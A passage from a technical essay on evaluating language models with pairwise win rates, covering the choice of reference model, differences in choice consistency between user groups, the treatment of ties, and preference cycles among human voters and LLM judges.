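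They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking from each anchor matched the round-robin ranking. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Anchors ranked near the middle gave the closest matches, and the strongest and weakest models gave the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from Gemma 3 27B had a tau of 0.957, meaning 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The ranking from OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, had a tau of 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order.

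Choosing the worst anchor instead of the best lowered the correlation with the round robin by 0.13 to 0.19 and the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in how well their round-robin rankings matched the human one. The choice of anchor therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, although evaluators usually give it much less thought.

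The strongest model makes a poor anchor because it wins too often. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when o3 is the anchor, those prompts give no information about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the judge reaches a different verdict for each when comparing them with the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

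The results are not split by user group, but one can infer a problem for group comparisons from them. A reference model may be near the ceiling for one group and in the middle of the range for another. The evaluator would then get a poor ranking of the candidates for the first group and a dependable one for the second.

Equal improvements would also look unequal in win rates. Suppose a new version of m is 1 logit better for both groups. If the old version was equal to r in group h, its win rate there rises from 50% to 73%. If r was 4 logits ahead in group g, the win rate there rises only from 1.8% to 4.7%. In percentage points, h appears to gain about eight times as much. The log-odds rise by 1 in both groups, but with 200 comparisons in g, the evaluator would have to detect that rise from about six additional wins.

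In the JudgeArena results for Polish, the reference model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may be too strong to show differences between the other models. Seven of the eight models had win rates between 0% and 6% against it. In Chinese, the same seven ranged from 7% to 23%, which leaves more room to tell them apart.

An extreme reference can also hide a gap. Suppose m serves g 1 logit better than h, and the reference serves both equally. The win rates might be 73% for g and 50% for h. Against a reference 3 logits weaker, they would be 98% and 95%. A developer who wants to report a small gap in percentage points therefore has a reason to choose a very weak or very strong reference.

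### Several references, round robins and pool averages

Using several references makes rankings more reliable. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked anchors at random, tau averaged 0.92 with one anchor and rose as they added more. But averaging the log-odds over several references only replaces r's gap between groups in the identity with the references' average gap. If most of the references serve h worse than g, the average gap will also favor g. This is a real risk when the groups use different languages, since most developers train on mostly English text.

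Some benchmarks also use different reference models for different kinds of prompts. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard compares models with o3-mini on hard prompts and with Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing. If group g mostly asked for code and group h mostly asked for stories, part of any gap between their win rates would reflect the difference between o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A round robin within each group uses no fixed reference, so it avoids the rank changes that a single reference can cause when preferences run in cycles, a problem that Xu and colleagues studied. But each group still gets its own set of Bradley–Terry scores with its own arbitrary zero, so the researcher still learns only how far apart the models are within each group.

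A common alternative is to average a model's win rate over all the other models in the pool. This removes the need to choose a reference, but the choice of pool then affects the gap in the same way. Suppose m gives both groups 8, and the pool contains two other models. Model a gives g 7 and h 5, and model b gives both groups 7. The average win rate of m is 73% in g and 84% in h, so m seems to favour h. Adding model c, which gives g 7 and h 9, leaves the average at 73% in g but lowers it to 65% in h. Now m seems to favour g, although it has not changed and treats both groups equally.

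The pool can affect rankings even when results aren't divided by group. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives the example of one model that scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and another that scores 12, 12 and 8. The second model has the higher win rate because it wins two of the three tests. Adding a third model that scores 9 on every test leaves the first two tied at an average win rate of two thirds. With more models like the third, the first model has the higher win rate.

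This also happens with real benchmark results. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) took the 15 most accurate models in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU and ranked them by their average position on accuracy, speed and a third technical measure. In 44 subjects, adding one more model reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. The rankings combined technical measures rather than users' preferences, so the figure of 44 does not apply to group win rates. But *fev-bench* (2025) shows in an appendix that averaging positions is equivalent to averaging win rates. According to the same appendix, Bradley–Terry scores also produce the same order, so switching to them would not stop the ranking from depending on which models are included.

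An average win rate can be harder to rig than an average score. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many test datasets a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to the top of a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks for a leaderboard that uses average win rates and 13 for one that uses average scores. Their analysis keeps the set of competing models fixed, though, so it doesn't cover rigging by someone who chooses which models to include.

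### When a fixed reference is right

Sometimes the question determines the reference model. If an organisation is about to replace r with m, it needs to know how much its users will gain over r, the product they have now. In the case where m gives both groups 8 and r gives g 7 and h 5, the win rates of 73% for g and 95% for h correctly indicate that h gains more. When both win rates are 73%, both groups gain equally and h stays as far behind as it was. The organisation would still need other evidence to know that h was behind.

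Don-Yehiya and colleagues also recommend using a natural anchor where there is one, such as an existing training method that a new method is meant to improve on. They advise against using the same data to draw conclusions about other pairs of models. The original Aya model is a natural anchor for the retrained one. The retrained model's win rates against the original, 59.0% in English and 55.5% in Chinese, estimate the effect of the extra training in each language, which win rates against Llama 3 cannot do.

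The argument assumes that both groups use r. If groups g and h use different assistants, measuring their gains requires a separate reference for each group. For people who have no assistant, the relevant alternative might be a web search or asking a colleague. A reference also goes out of date once the organisation replaces r, because win rates against r then no longer measure what users would gain from the next change.

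A fixed reference also means that one careful study of r can be enough for all the candidates. If researchers can find out by other means how well r serves each group, and can express the results in the same units as the log-odds, they can use the identity to calculate the gap for every candidate they have tested against r. For example, if r serves h 2 logits worse than g, and m's log-odds of winning are 2 higher in h than in g, then m serves both groups equally.

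## When groups differ in how consistently they choose

The gap identity assumes that both groups have the same consistency parameter. Without that assumption, the log-odds of a win in group g are

L_g = β_g × (u_g(m) − u_g(r))

Votes show how large L_g is, but not how much of it comes from consistency and how much from the gain in utility. A win rate of 75%, for example, corresponds to log-odds of 1.10. If group h has β = 1 and group g has β = 2, both reach that win rate when m is 1.10 points better for h and 0.55 points better for g, so h gains twice as much. More votes would make the estimate of the win rate more precise but would not resolve this ambiguity.

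Groups could easily differ in how consistently they choose. People will more often pick the answer that is worse for them if they vote on a phone between other tasks, read in a second language or know little about the subject.

Some conclusions about which group gains more hold unless the groups differ greatly in consistency. In the earlier example, m had a win rate of 70% in group g and 55% in group h, or log-odds of 0.85 and 0.20. Group h gains more than g only if g is over 4.2 times as consistent as h. An evaluator who finds that implausible can conclude that g gains more, but not how much more.

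Differences in consistency within a group can make win rates more misleading than differences between groups can. Suppose half of a group prefers m by 1 point and chooses fairly consistently (β = 2), while the other half prefers r by 1 point and chooses less consistently (β = 0.5). The first half picks m 88% of the time and the second half picks it 38% of the time. The group's win rate for m is then 63%, even though its average gain from m is zero.

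### Thurstone's unit of measurement

Psychologists ran into this problem a century ago. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that a judge who sees the same specimen of handwriting twice may think better of it on one occasion than on the other. He treated the impressions that a specimen produces as a bell curve. Its centre is the specimen's value, S, and its standard deviation, σ, is what he called the *discriminal dispersion*. If the impressions of two specimens vary independently, then

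S_1 − S_2 = x × √(σ_1² + σ_2²)

where x converts the share of judgments in favour of specimen 1 into standard deviations on a bell curve. For a share of 75%, x is 0.67. If both specimens have the same dispersion, they lie 0.95 dispersions apart.

Thurstone measured differences between stimuli in dispersions because he had no other unit. *A Mental Unit of Measurement* explicitly defines the unit as the spread of impressions that one standard stimulus produces. Each group of judges therefore has its own unit. If impressions vary half as much in group g as in group h, a 75% win rate represents half as large a difference in g as in h.

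Thurstone was more concerned with differences in dispersion between specimens than between groups. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three pieces of handwriting, A, B and C. The dispersion of B is one and a half times that of A, and the dispersion of C is one and a half times that of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the difference in quality between B and C is one and a half times the difference between A and B.

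Thurstone's remedy was to estimate the dispersions along with the values. Four specimens give six pairs, and if the dispersions are not too unequal, the six shares are just enough to work out three values and three dispersions relative to the fourth specimen, which serves as the standard. An evaluator could use this approach to check whether a group finds one model's answers harder to judge than another's. To compare two groups, though, the evaluator would have to assume that the standard has the same dispersion in both. Thurstone also described a simpler version in which all dispersions are equal, but warned against assuming this without an experimental test. A Bradley–Terry model with one β for everybody makes much the same assumption.

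### Scale in models of consumer choice

Economists and market researchers who study how people choose between products or travel routes call the consistency parameter *scale*. Their models multiply it by the weights that people give to price, speed and so on. As Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, the data determine only scale multiplied by the weights, not either one separately. By convention, analysts usually set scale to 1.

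Swait and Louviere proposed a way to deal with groups in 1993. *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models* (Kuha and Mills, 2017) explains that models of this type let the amount of noise differ between groups but assume that the weights are the same. Suppose three candidates have win rates of 60%, 69% and 77% in group g and 55%, 60% and 65% in group h. The log-odds are about 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 in g and about half as large in h. Under Swait and Louviere's assumption, h gains as much as g from every candidate but chooses half as consistently. The votes would fit equally well if h were as consistent as g but gained half as much from every candidate.

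The votes can still rule out some explanations. If the third candidate had log-odds of 1.2 in h as well, no single difference in consistency could explain all three results, and the groups would have to differ in what they gain from at least one candidate. When the log-odds are proportional, however, an analyst who uses the method is assuming the answer to the fairness question. The method makes more sense for an analyst who already believes that two groups want the same things and wants to pool their data.

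Other researchers have tried to separate scale from taste person by person. Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, fitted models to ten datasets to examine whether some consumers simply choose more randomly than others. Hess and Rose call such attempts misguided. They argue that these models may fit better only because they allow more flexible patterns of taste, so a better fit doesn't show that the models have isolated randomness. They think scale and taste should be separable if a second set of measurements depends on the same scale parameter. For votes on chatbots, attention checks might provide those measurements, if the people who fail them are also the people who vote inconsistently.

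### Allison's biochemists

Sociologists mostly know the problem from Allison's (1999) *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, which uses the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists as an example. In separate logistic regressions, each additional published article raised the odds of promotion to associate professor by about 8% for men and 4% for women, so women appeared to get half as much credit for their work.

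Allison pointed out another explanation. If factors missing from the data matter more in women's careers, women's promotions will look noisier, and every factor in the data will seem to have a weaker effect for women. All the measured effects were smaller for women, at 25% to 86% of their size for men.

Allison's remedy is to assume that at least one factor has the same true effect in both groups. The ratio of that factor's two estimated effects then gives the ratio of the noise levels, which the analyst can use to correct the other estimates. When he assumed that all the effects were equal and let only the noise differ, he estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 26% lower for men. This model did not fit significantly worse than one with separate effects for each sex (p = 0.13), so the apparent penalty on women's articles might be an artefact of the difference in noise. He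 cautioned against drawing conclusions about real promotions from such a reduced set of variables.

Allison acknowledged that the method can miss uniform differences between groups because it attributes them to noise. If a university gave women 40% less credit for everything, every true effect would be 40% smaller for women, but the test would probably detect no difference, however large the sample.

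For votes, the equivalent of a factor with equal effects is an *anchor pair*, two answers whose difference in quality is the same for both groups. An evaluator might show everyone a good answer and a copy with the second half deleted. If g picks the complete answer 88% of the time and h picks it 73% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and 1, so g is twice as consistent. A 75% win rate for m in both groups would then mean h gains twice as much as g. This works only if deleting half the answer lowers its quality equally for both groups and if people vote as carefully on the anchor pair as on other pairs.

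Kuha and Mills think that most researchers who worry about Allison's problem don't have it. The problem arises only if the researcher wants to know about a hidden quantity behind the yes-or-no outcome. An evaluator who wants to know how often users in each group prefer m can compare the win rates directly. But asking which group gains more is asking about utility, and Kuha and Mills accept that in models of choice the hidden quantity can be what the researcher really wants to study. In such cases they advise measuring it better, with at least three indicators, at least two of which relate to it in the same way in both groups. For example, an evaluator could supplement the pairwise choice with a rating and a record of whether the user went on to use the answer.

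### What ties do to the comparison

Thurstone's law does not allow judges to call two specimens equal, but many voting sites do, and groups may differ in how readily they use that option. Take two groups of 100 voters:

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, tie = half | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group g | 54 | 36 | 10 | 59% | 60% |
| Group h | 36 | 24 | 40 | 56% | 60% |

When they pick a winner, both groups favour the candidate 60 to 40. Counting each tie as half a win pulls a group's win rate towards 50% in proportion to its share of ties. The groups tie at different rates, so their win rates end up 3 points apart.

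Whether that gap is an error depends on why people choose a tie. If some users in h press the tie button because they can't be bothered to read closely, their ties are weak evidence about the answers, and dropping them is reasonable. If they press it because the answers are equally good for them, h does gain less on average, and dropping the ties would hide this.

A third possibility is that users declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below some threshold. If we add this threshold, t, to the Bradley–Terry rule, a gain of d gives log-odds of d − t for a win and −d − t for a loss. With β = 1 in both groups, the votes then imply a gain of 0.37 and a threshold of 0.21 in g, and a gain of 0.29 and a threshold of 0.86 in h. For the same votes, dropping the ties implies a gain of 0.41 in both groups, and counting them as half-wins implies 0.36 in g and 0.24 in h.

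If evaluators remove the tie button, the gap still depends on how people who would have declared a tie choose. If they choose at random, g again scores 59% and h 56%. If they lean the same way as everyone else, both score 60%. Evaluators should therefore publish wins, losses and ties separately for each group, so that readers can see how much a gap depends on the treatment of ties.

### Test items that change with the language

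In psychological testing, a test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same true level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Applied to votes, it requires that two users who gain equally from m are equally likely to pick m. Groups with different values of β violate it. The paper also mentions a weaker form, metric invariance, under which scores on a question depend equally strongly on the trait in every group, but the question may be easier for one group overall. For votes, the nearest equivalent is equal β across groups.

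Invariance can fail for some questions on a test and hold for others. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another equally able group. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for DIF in two translated benchmarks. They gave about a hundred language models MGSM's 250 maths problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven.

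A model may do worse in Swahili because it knows less Swahili, so lower scores alone don't show that a question has changed. Dhar and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question separately in each language. They then used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors to align each language's scale with the English one. Any other question that was still significantly easier or harder than in English counted as having DIF.

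On average, they flagged 48.3% of the tested maths problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions. The mean shifts in difficulty were 1.14 and 1.50 logits. Across both benchmarks, a typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points, and by about 38 points for flagged questions. Swahili had the highest share of flagged knowledge questions, at 69%.

The closest counterpart of β in such tests is *discrimination*, which describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty was. On the maths problems, agreement was 0.19 for discrimination and 0.53 for difficulty, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical rankings in all languages). Dhar and colleagues could not test individual questions for shifts in discrimination because they found no set of questions stable enough to use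 as anchors.

These results come from models answering test questions, not people voting on preferences, so they don't estimate how much β varies between groups of users. They do show that the same questions can function very differently across languages, even after careful adjustment for overall performance, and that researchers can check for this.

A similar check on votes would need both groups to judge the same pairs of answers, including several anchor pairs. The evaluator would use the anchors to estimate the ratio of β_g to β_h, rescale the log-odds of the other pairs and flag those that still differed between the groups. A flag would be harder to interpret than on a maths test, where the right answer is the same for everyone. Older users might prefer a longer answer because it serves them better, and the evaluator wants to keep that difference. The evaluator would also have to choose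 the anchors using outside knowledge of what both groups need, because choosing pairs that happen to get similar votes would assume that the groups are equally consistent.

### Asking the same person again

Halpern and colleagues pointed out that an evaluator with only one vote per user cannot tell whether users are indifferent or disagree with each other. Thurstone was willing to apply his law to a group in which each person judges a pair once, as long as the group "is not split in some curious way". A group is split in this way if some people love long answers and others hate them.

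Asking users to repeat the same comparison shows whether a group's votes are split because individual users choose inconsistently or because users consistently disagree with each other. Suppose m wins 70% of votes in each of two groups. In the first, every user picks m with probability 70%. In the second, 70% of users always pick m and the rest never do. If everyone votes twice, 58% of users in the first group give the same answer both times, compared with 100% in the second.

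Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repeats it takes to rank models by average utility. The number depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. The obvious method is to estimate each user's gain from that user's own votes and average the results. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1 in their setting, the method caps each estimate at 1. If a user's true gain is 1, the estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and averaging over more users doesn't remove this bias. In the worst case, the number of repeats per user and task has to grow as 1/Δ², so a gap one tenth the size requires 100 times as many.

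Better methods need a number that grows only as log(1/Δ), which adds a fixed number of repeats each time the gap shrinks by a factor of ten. One of them replaces the log-odds of a user's votes with a difference of harmonic sums. Write H_k for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. A user who picks m in W out of d votes gets an estimated gain of

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β

With β = 1, four wins and one loss give an estimate of 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. Five wins out of five give 2.28, whereas the ordinary log-odds would be infinite. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows.

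Aiyer and Shao also proved that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. With d votes per user, an evaluator can learn the average of the users' win probabilities, the average of their squares and so on up to the d-th power, but nothing more about how the probabilities are distributed. Two populations can match on all of these averages even when a different model has the higher average utility in each.

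The average number of comparisons per user and task can be much lower than the maximum. Another method from the same paper randomly chooses how many repeats to use for each user and task, usually very few, and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons. The evaluator still needs many users, because the number of user-task combinations required grows roughly as 1/Δ² even with the better methods.

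Existing data contain too few repeated votes by the same user on the same pair. Aiyer and Shao note that the Chatbot Arena data available in January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Visitors to that site type their own prompts and seldom judge the same pair twice. New studies could collect repeated votes, but the theory treats a user's repeated votes as independent, and a person who remembers the pair may repeat the earlier choice and appear more consistent than they are.

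The theory also assumes that β is known and equal for everyone. Repeated comparisons can show that a user picks m 75% of the time, but that user may have gained 1.10 points with β = 1 or 0.55 with β = 2. If an evaluator sets β to 1 for both groups and the true value in g is 2, the estimated gain for g will be twice the real one, and more votes from its members won't correct this.

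## Preference cycles and what a reference comparison can predict

Evaluators who have tested two candidates, A and C, against the same reference often use the results to decide which of the two a group prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model this works because log-odds add up. If L(A,C) is the log-odds that A beats C, then

L(A,C) = L(A,r) + L(r,C)

For example, if A beats r 70% of the time and r beats C 55% of the time, we can predict without a direct comparison that A should beat C 74% of the time.

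Real choices can break this rule. Under *soft intransitivity*, the win rate of A over C differs from the prediction, but A still beats C. Under *hard intransitivity*, A beats r and r beats C, yet C beats A. The three models then form a *cycle*, and no ranking agrees with all three results. A cycle can come from users who disagree with each other, from individuals whose criteria shift between pairs, or from an erratic judge.

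### Cycles among consistent users

Suppose a group consists of three equal camps. One ranks three models A-B-C from best to worst, another ranks them B-C-A, and the last ranks them C-A-B. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Against B as the reference, A wins 67% of the time and C wins 33%, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. But C beats A 67% to 33%, because two of the three camps prefer C.

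The 67% is good evidence that most of the group prefers A to B, but not that A is better for the group than C. If A had been the reference, C would have ranked first, and if C had been the reference, B would have. An organisation could replace B with A, then A with C, then C with B, pleasing two thirds of its users each time and ending up with the model it started with.

*Intransitive Machines* (Poddiakov, 2018) gives a physical version of the paradox. Single pencils can always be ordered by length, but sets of pencils can form a cycle when compared by which set has the longer pencil more often. Similarly, a win rate records only which model wins more often.

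A ranking by average utility cannot form a cycle, so one model may still be best on average. Suppose the A-B-C camp gets 10 points from A, 1 from B and 0 from C, while the other camps get 2, 1 and 0 from their first, second and third choices. A then averages 3.7 points, and B and C average 1 point each, although C beats A in the votes.

Two groups can have identical results against a reference but opposite preferences between the candidates. In this invented example, each group splits evenly among three rankings.

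| Group | Rankings | A's win rate against B | C's win rate against B | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | A-B-C, B-C-A, C-A-B | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| h | A-B-C, A-C-B, B-A-C | 67% | 33% | 100% |

Both candidates satisfy win-rate parity against B, and A looks like the better choice for both groups. Everyone in h does prefer A to C, but two thirds of g prefer C to A. Evaluators could see this if they split g into its camps, but they may not be able to identify the camps by age or language.

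### Shifting criteria and erratic judges

One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choosing between gambles chose the larger prize when the chances of winning were nearly equal, and the better chance when the chances differed a lot. A chatbot user might similarly ignore small differences in accuracy and pick the shorter answer. If answer B is longer and slightly more accurate than A, and C is longer and slightly more accurate than B, this user prefers A to B and B to C. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is too large to ignore, so the user prefers C to A.

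Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined this kind of evidence in 2011 and found that most of the choices could instead be explained by people whose ranking changes over time but is consistent whenever they choose. On this view, a single person is like Condorcet's group, except that the different rankings belong to different moments rather than different camps.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found a similar pattern in the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models repeatedly made pairwise choices, such as which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all the tests, random noise around one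 ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

A judge's random errors can also produce cycles. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Over many prompts, such errors average out and push every win rate towards 50%. Systematic errors persist, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, for instance, can create a false cycle unless the evaluator balances the order of the answers.

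### What two reference comparisons guarantee

Some conclusions survive even if users disagree with each other. Suppose that, for any given prompt, every user in the group has a consistent ranking of the three models. Anyone who prefers A to r and r to C must then prefer A to C. Leaving out the subscript for the group, the share of comparisons that A loses to r is 1 − W(A,r), and the share that r loses to C is 1 − W(r,C). In the worst case these losses never overlap, so

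W(A,C) ≥ 1 − [1 − W(A,r)] − [1 − W(r,C)] = W(A,r) + W(r,C) − 1

A must therefore beat C if the two win rates sum to more than 1.5. Because W(r,C) equals 1 − W(C,r), the guaranteed minimum also equals W(A,r) − W(C,r), the difference between the two candidates' win rates against the reference. A is certain to beat C only if this difference is more than 50 percentage points.

In Condorcet's example the lead is 33 points, and A's actual win rate against C is also 33%, so A's and C's scores against the reference cannot by themselves guarantee a higher rate. If A scores 70% and C scores 45%, A is guaranteed to win only 25% of their comparisons, although the Bradley–Terry model predicts 74%. The guarantee is more useful when the models are very unequal. On the original AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Alpaca 7B scored 26.5%, so a judge with consistent rankings would have to prefer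 GPT-4 to Alpaca 7B on at least 69% of the prompts.

Going through more than one reference weakens the guarantee. If A beats r 80% of the time and r beats C 80% of the time, A must win at least 60% of its comparisons with C. If C also beats D 80% of the time, A's guaranteed minimum win rate against D is only 40%.

The guarantee still holds when ties count as half a win, including for users who declare a tie whenever the difference is too small to matter to them. It also holds for people whose ranking changes from moment to moment, as long as the pair on the screen does not affect which ranking they use. This includes Bradley–Terry choosers, who choose as if they drew a new ranking at random each time.

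The guarantee does not cover the kind of user Tversky described, because the criterion that matters to them depends on which pair they are comparing. If everyone chose like the user who ignores small differences in accuracy, A would beat B every time, B would beat C every time, and A would never beat C. The guarantee can also fail if A and C were compared with the reference on different prompts or by different kinds of users.

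### Why the thresholds for dice do not apply

Statisticians have found lower thresholds for a related problem. Bradley Efron designed four dice in which each die beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability 2/3. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, apply the mathematics of such dice to medical trials that count wins between random pairs of patients. In a trial with 25,371 participants, they found four treatment groups that formed a cycle, though each beat the next only very narrowly.

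C cannot beat A if A's win rate against r multiplied by r's win rate against C is at least 1/2, as it is when both rates are 71% or more. In a cycle of three treatments, the win rates cannot all be above 61.8%. Both results assume that the three treatments' outcomes are independent.

Votes by the same users can break both rules. Suppose 44% of a group ranks the models A-r-C, 28% r-C-A and 28% C-A-r. Then A beats r and r beats C, each 72% of the time. The product is 0.52, so C could not win against A if the outcomes were independent. But C beats A 56% to 44%. Condorcet's camps break the other rule, since all three win rates in their cycle are 67%.

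The difference is that each user's preferences link the results. The 28% who prefer r to A are different people from the 28% who prefer C to r, so all of them can prefer C to A. When outcomes are independent, A's bad results sometimes coincide with r's, so this complete separation is impossible. The difference grows with the length of the cycle. Independent outcomes cannot form a cycle with every win rate above 75%. But if users split into ten equal camps, and each camp starts the same circular ranking of ten models one place later than the previous camp, each model beats the next 90% of the time.

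The dice thresholds would apply if different users rated each model separately and the evaluator paired their ratings at random, which is the design that leads to Hand's paradox. Counting ties as half a win would not prevent cycles in this design either. *The Success-Odds* (Brunner, 2020) uses this rule in an example with three dice, where two of the dice each beat the next with a score of 57%.

### How often language-model judges produce cycles

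Cycles are possible but not necessarily common. Xu and colleagues looked for them by having GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers from 20 models to the AlpacaEval instructions. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its preferences, treating an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

They studied four sets of three models in detail. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 8% of the instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality. Most of these inconsistencies involved ties, such as a judge rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. A judge that cannot detect small differences will do this without having circular preferences. Without the tie band, the rates fell to at most 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

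Across all the instructions, the 20 models formed no cycles when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge and the order was balanced. With one verdict per pair in a random order instead, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

They did find soft intransitivity with balanced orders. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons against each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. This example is weak evidence by itself, because the discrepancy is only about one and a half standard errors if each of the 805 instructions counts as an independent win or loss.

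Replacing the single reference with a round robin brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. With a correction for answer length, Kendall's tau rose from 0.821 to 0.863, which means the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. Cycles may explain only part of this gain, because a round robin also collects far more verdicts and doesn't rely on a single strong reference.

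Newer judges also produce few true cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six models as judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3 12B, on school texts and student essays. The share of text triples that formed a strict cycle rounded to 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts. Inconsistent triples with two ties and one win were much more common, at 4% to 29%. But people wrote these texts, and chatbot answers may be closer in quality.

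*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used chatbot answers and traced most inconsistencies to ties. In its standard procedure, a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie. Under this procedure, GPT-4o gave inconsistent verdicts in 11.7% of sets of four answers. The rate fell to 2.8% when the researchers added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders and took the most likely one.

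Some figures that look like evidence of preference cycles mostly measure sensitivity to answer order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on six answers would have to change to make a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average was 1.1 when the answers came from six models of different strength and 4.1 when they all came from one model. When the judge's verdict on a pair depends on the order of the answers, at least one change is always needed. Such verdicts account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1 changes, so cycles account for at most about 0.35.

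In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) allowed no ties, so they counted only true cycles. Four judges, all older models such as GPT-4o-mini, compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles on four criteria. Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one.

The two sets of figures are consistent because eight summaries form 56 triples. If 2% of triples formed cycles independently of each other, about two thirds of articles would have at least one. A few articles had many more cycles. On one, Mistral Small 3.1 produced cycles in 30% of triples, more than the 25% expected from choosing at random. An evaluator with thousands of prompts can ignore such cases, but one with 30 prompts for a small user group may not be able to.

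### Cycles in human votes

The clearest cycle in human votes comes from an old, small sample. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) examined 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models and found a cycle among three that ranked near the bottom. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists the same three models as an exception to consistent ranking in Chatbot Arena data. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B, which beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy, which beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B. The full sample averages about 170 conversations per pair of models, so the cycle could be due to chance. It did not affect the choice of a winner, because one model beat all the others.

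Soft intransitivity has much stronger support. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. If that factor multiplies the log-odds, a predicted win rate of 60% becomes 64%. The proposed explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ.

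When the reference is an earlier version of the candidate, the candidate's lead will seem larger than its results against other models imply. But the order of the leaderboard barely changed when the researchers corrected for this effect.

### Do cycles occur within user groups?

Evaluators can reasonably reply that cycles between whole models are too rare to worry about. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes large amounts of intransitivity as empirically rare in pairwise competitions generally. When one model is clearly better than another, most users agree, and their agreement prevents a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, but the proof assumes that people rank answers at random,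 which they do not.

This is a good defence of overall leaderboards, at least for models that are far apart. It is weaker for user groups, because the evidence comes mainly from language-model judges and from votes pooled across users. Pooling can hide cycles. Suppose group g consists of Condorcet's three camps and an equally large group h has three camps with the reverse rankings. Each group has a cycle with win rates of 67%, but the cycles run in opposite directions, so every pooled win rate is exactly 50%.

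Human preferences vary enough to make cycles within groups plausible. Chawla and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 2.6 different rankings to model people's answers to the runaway-car dilemmas. Whether a mixture of rankings produces a cycle depends on which rankings people hold and how many people hold each one.

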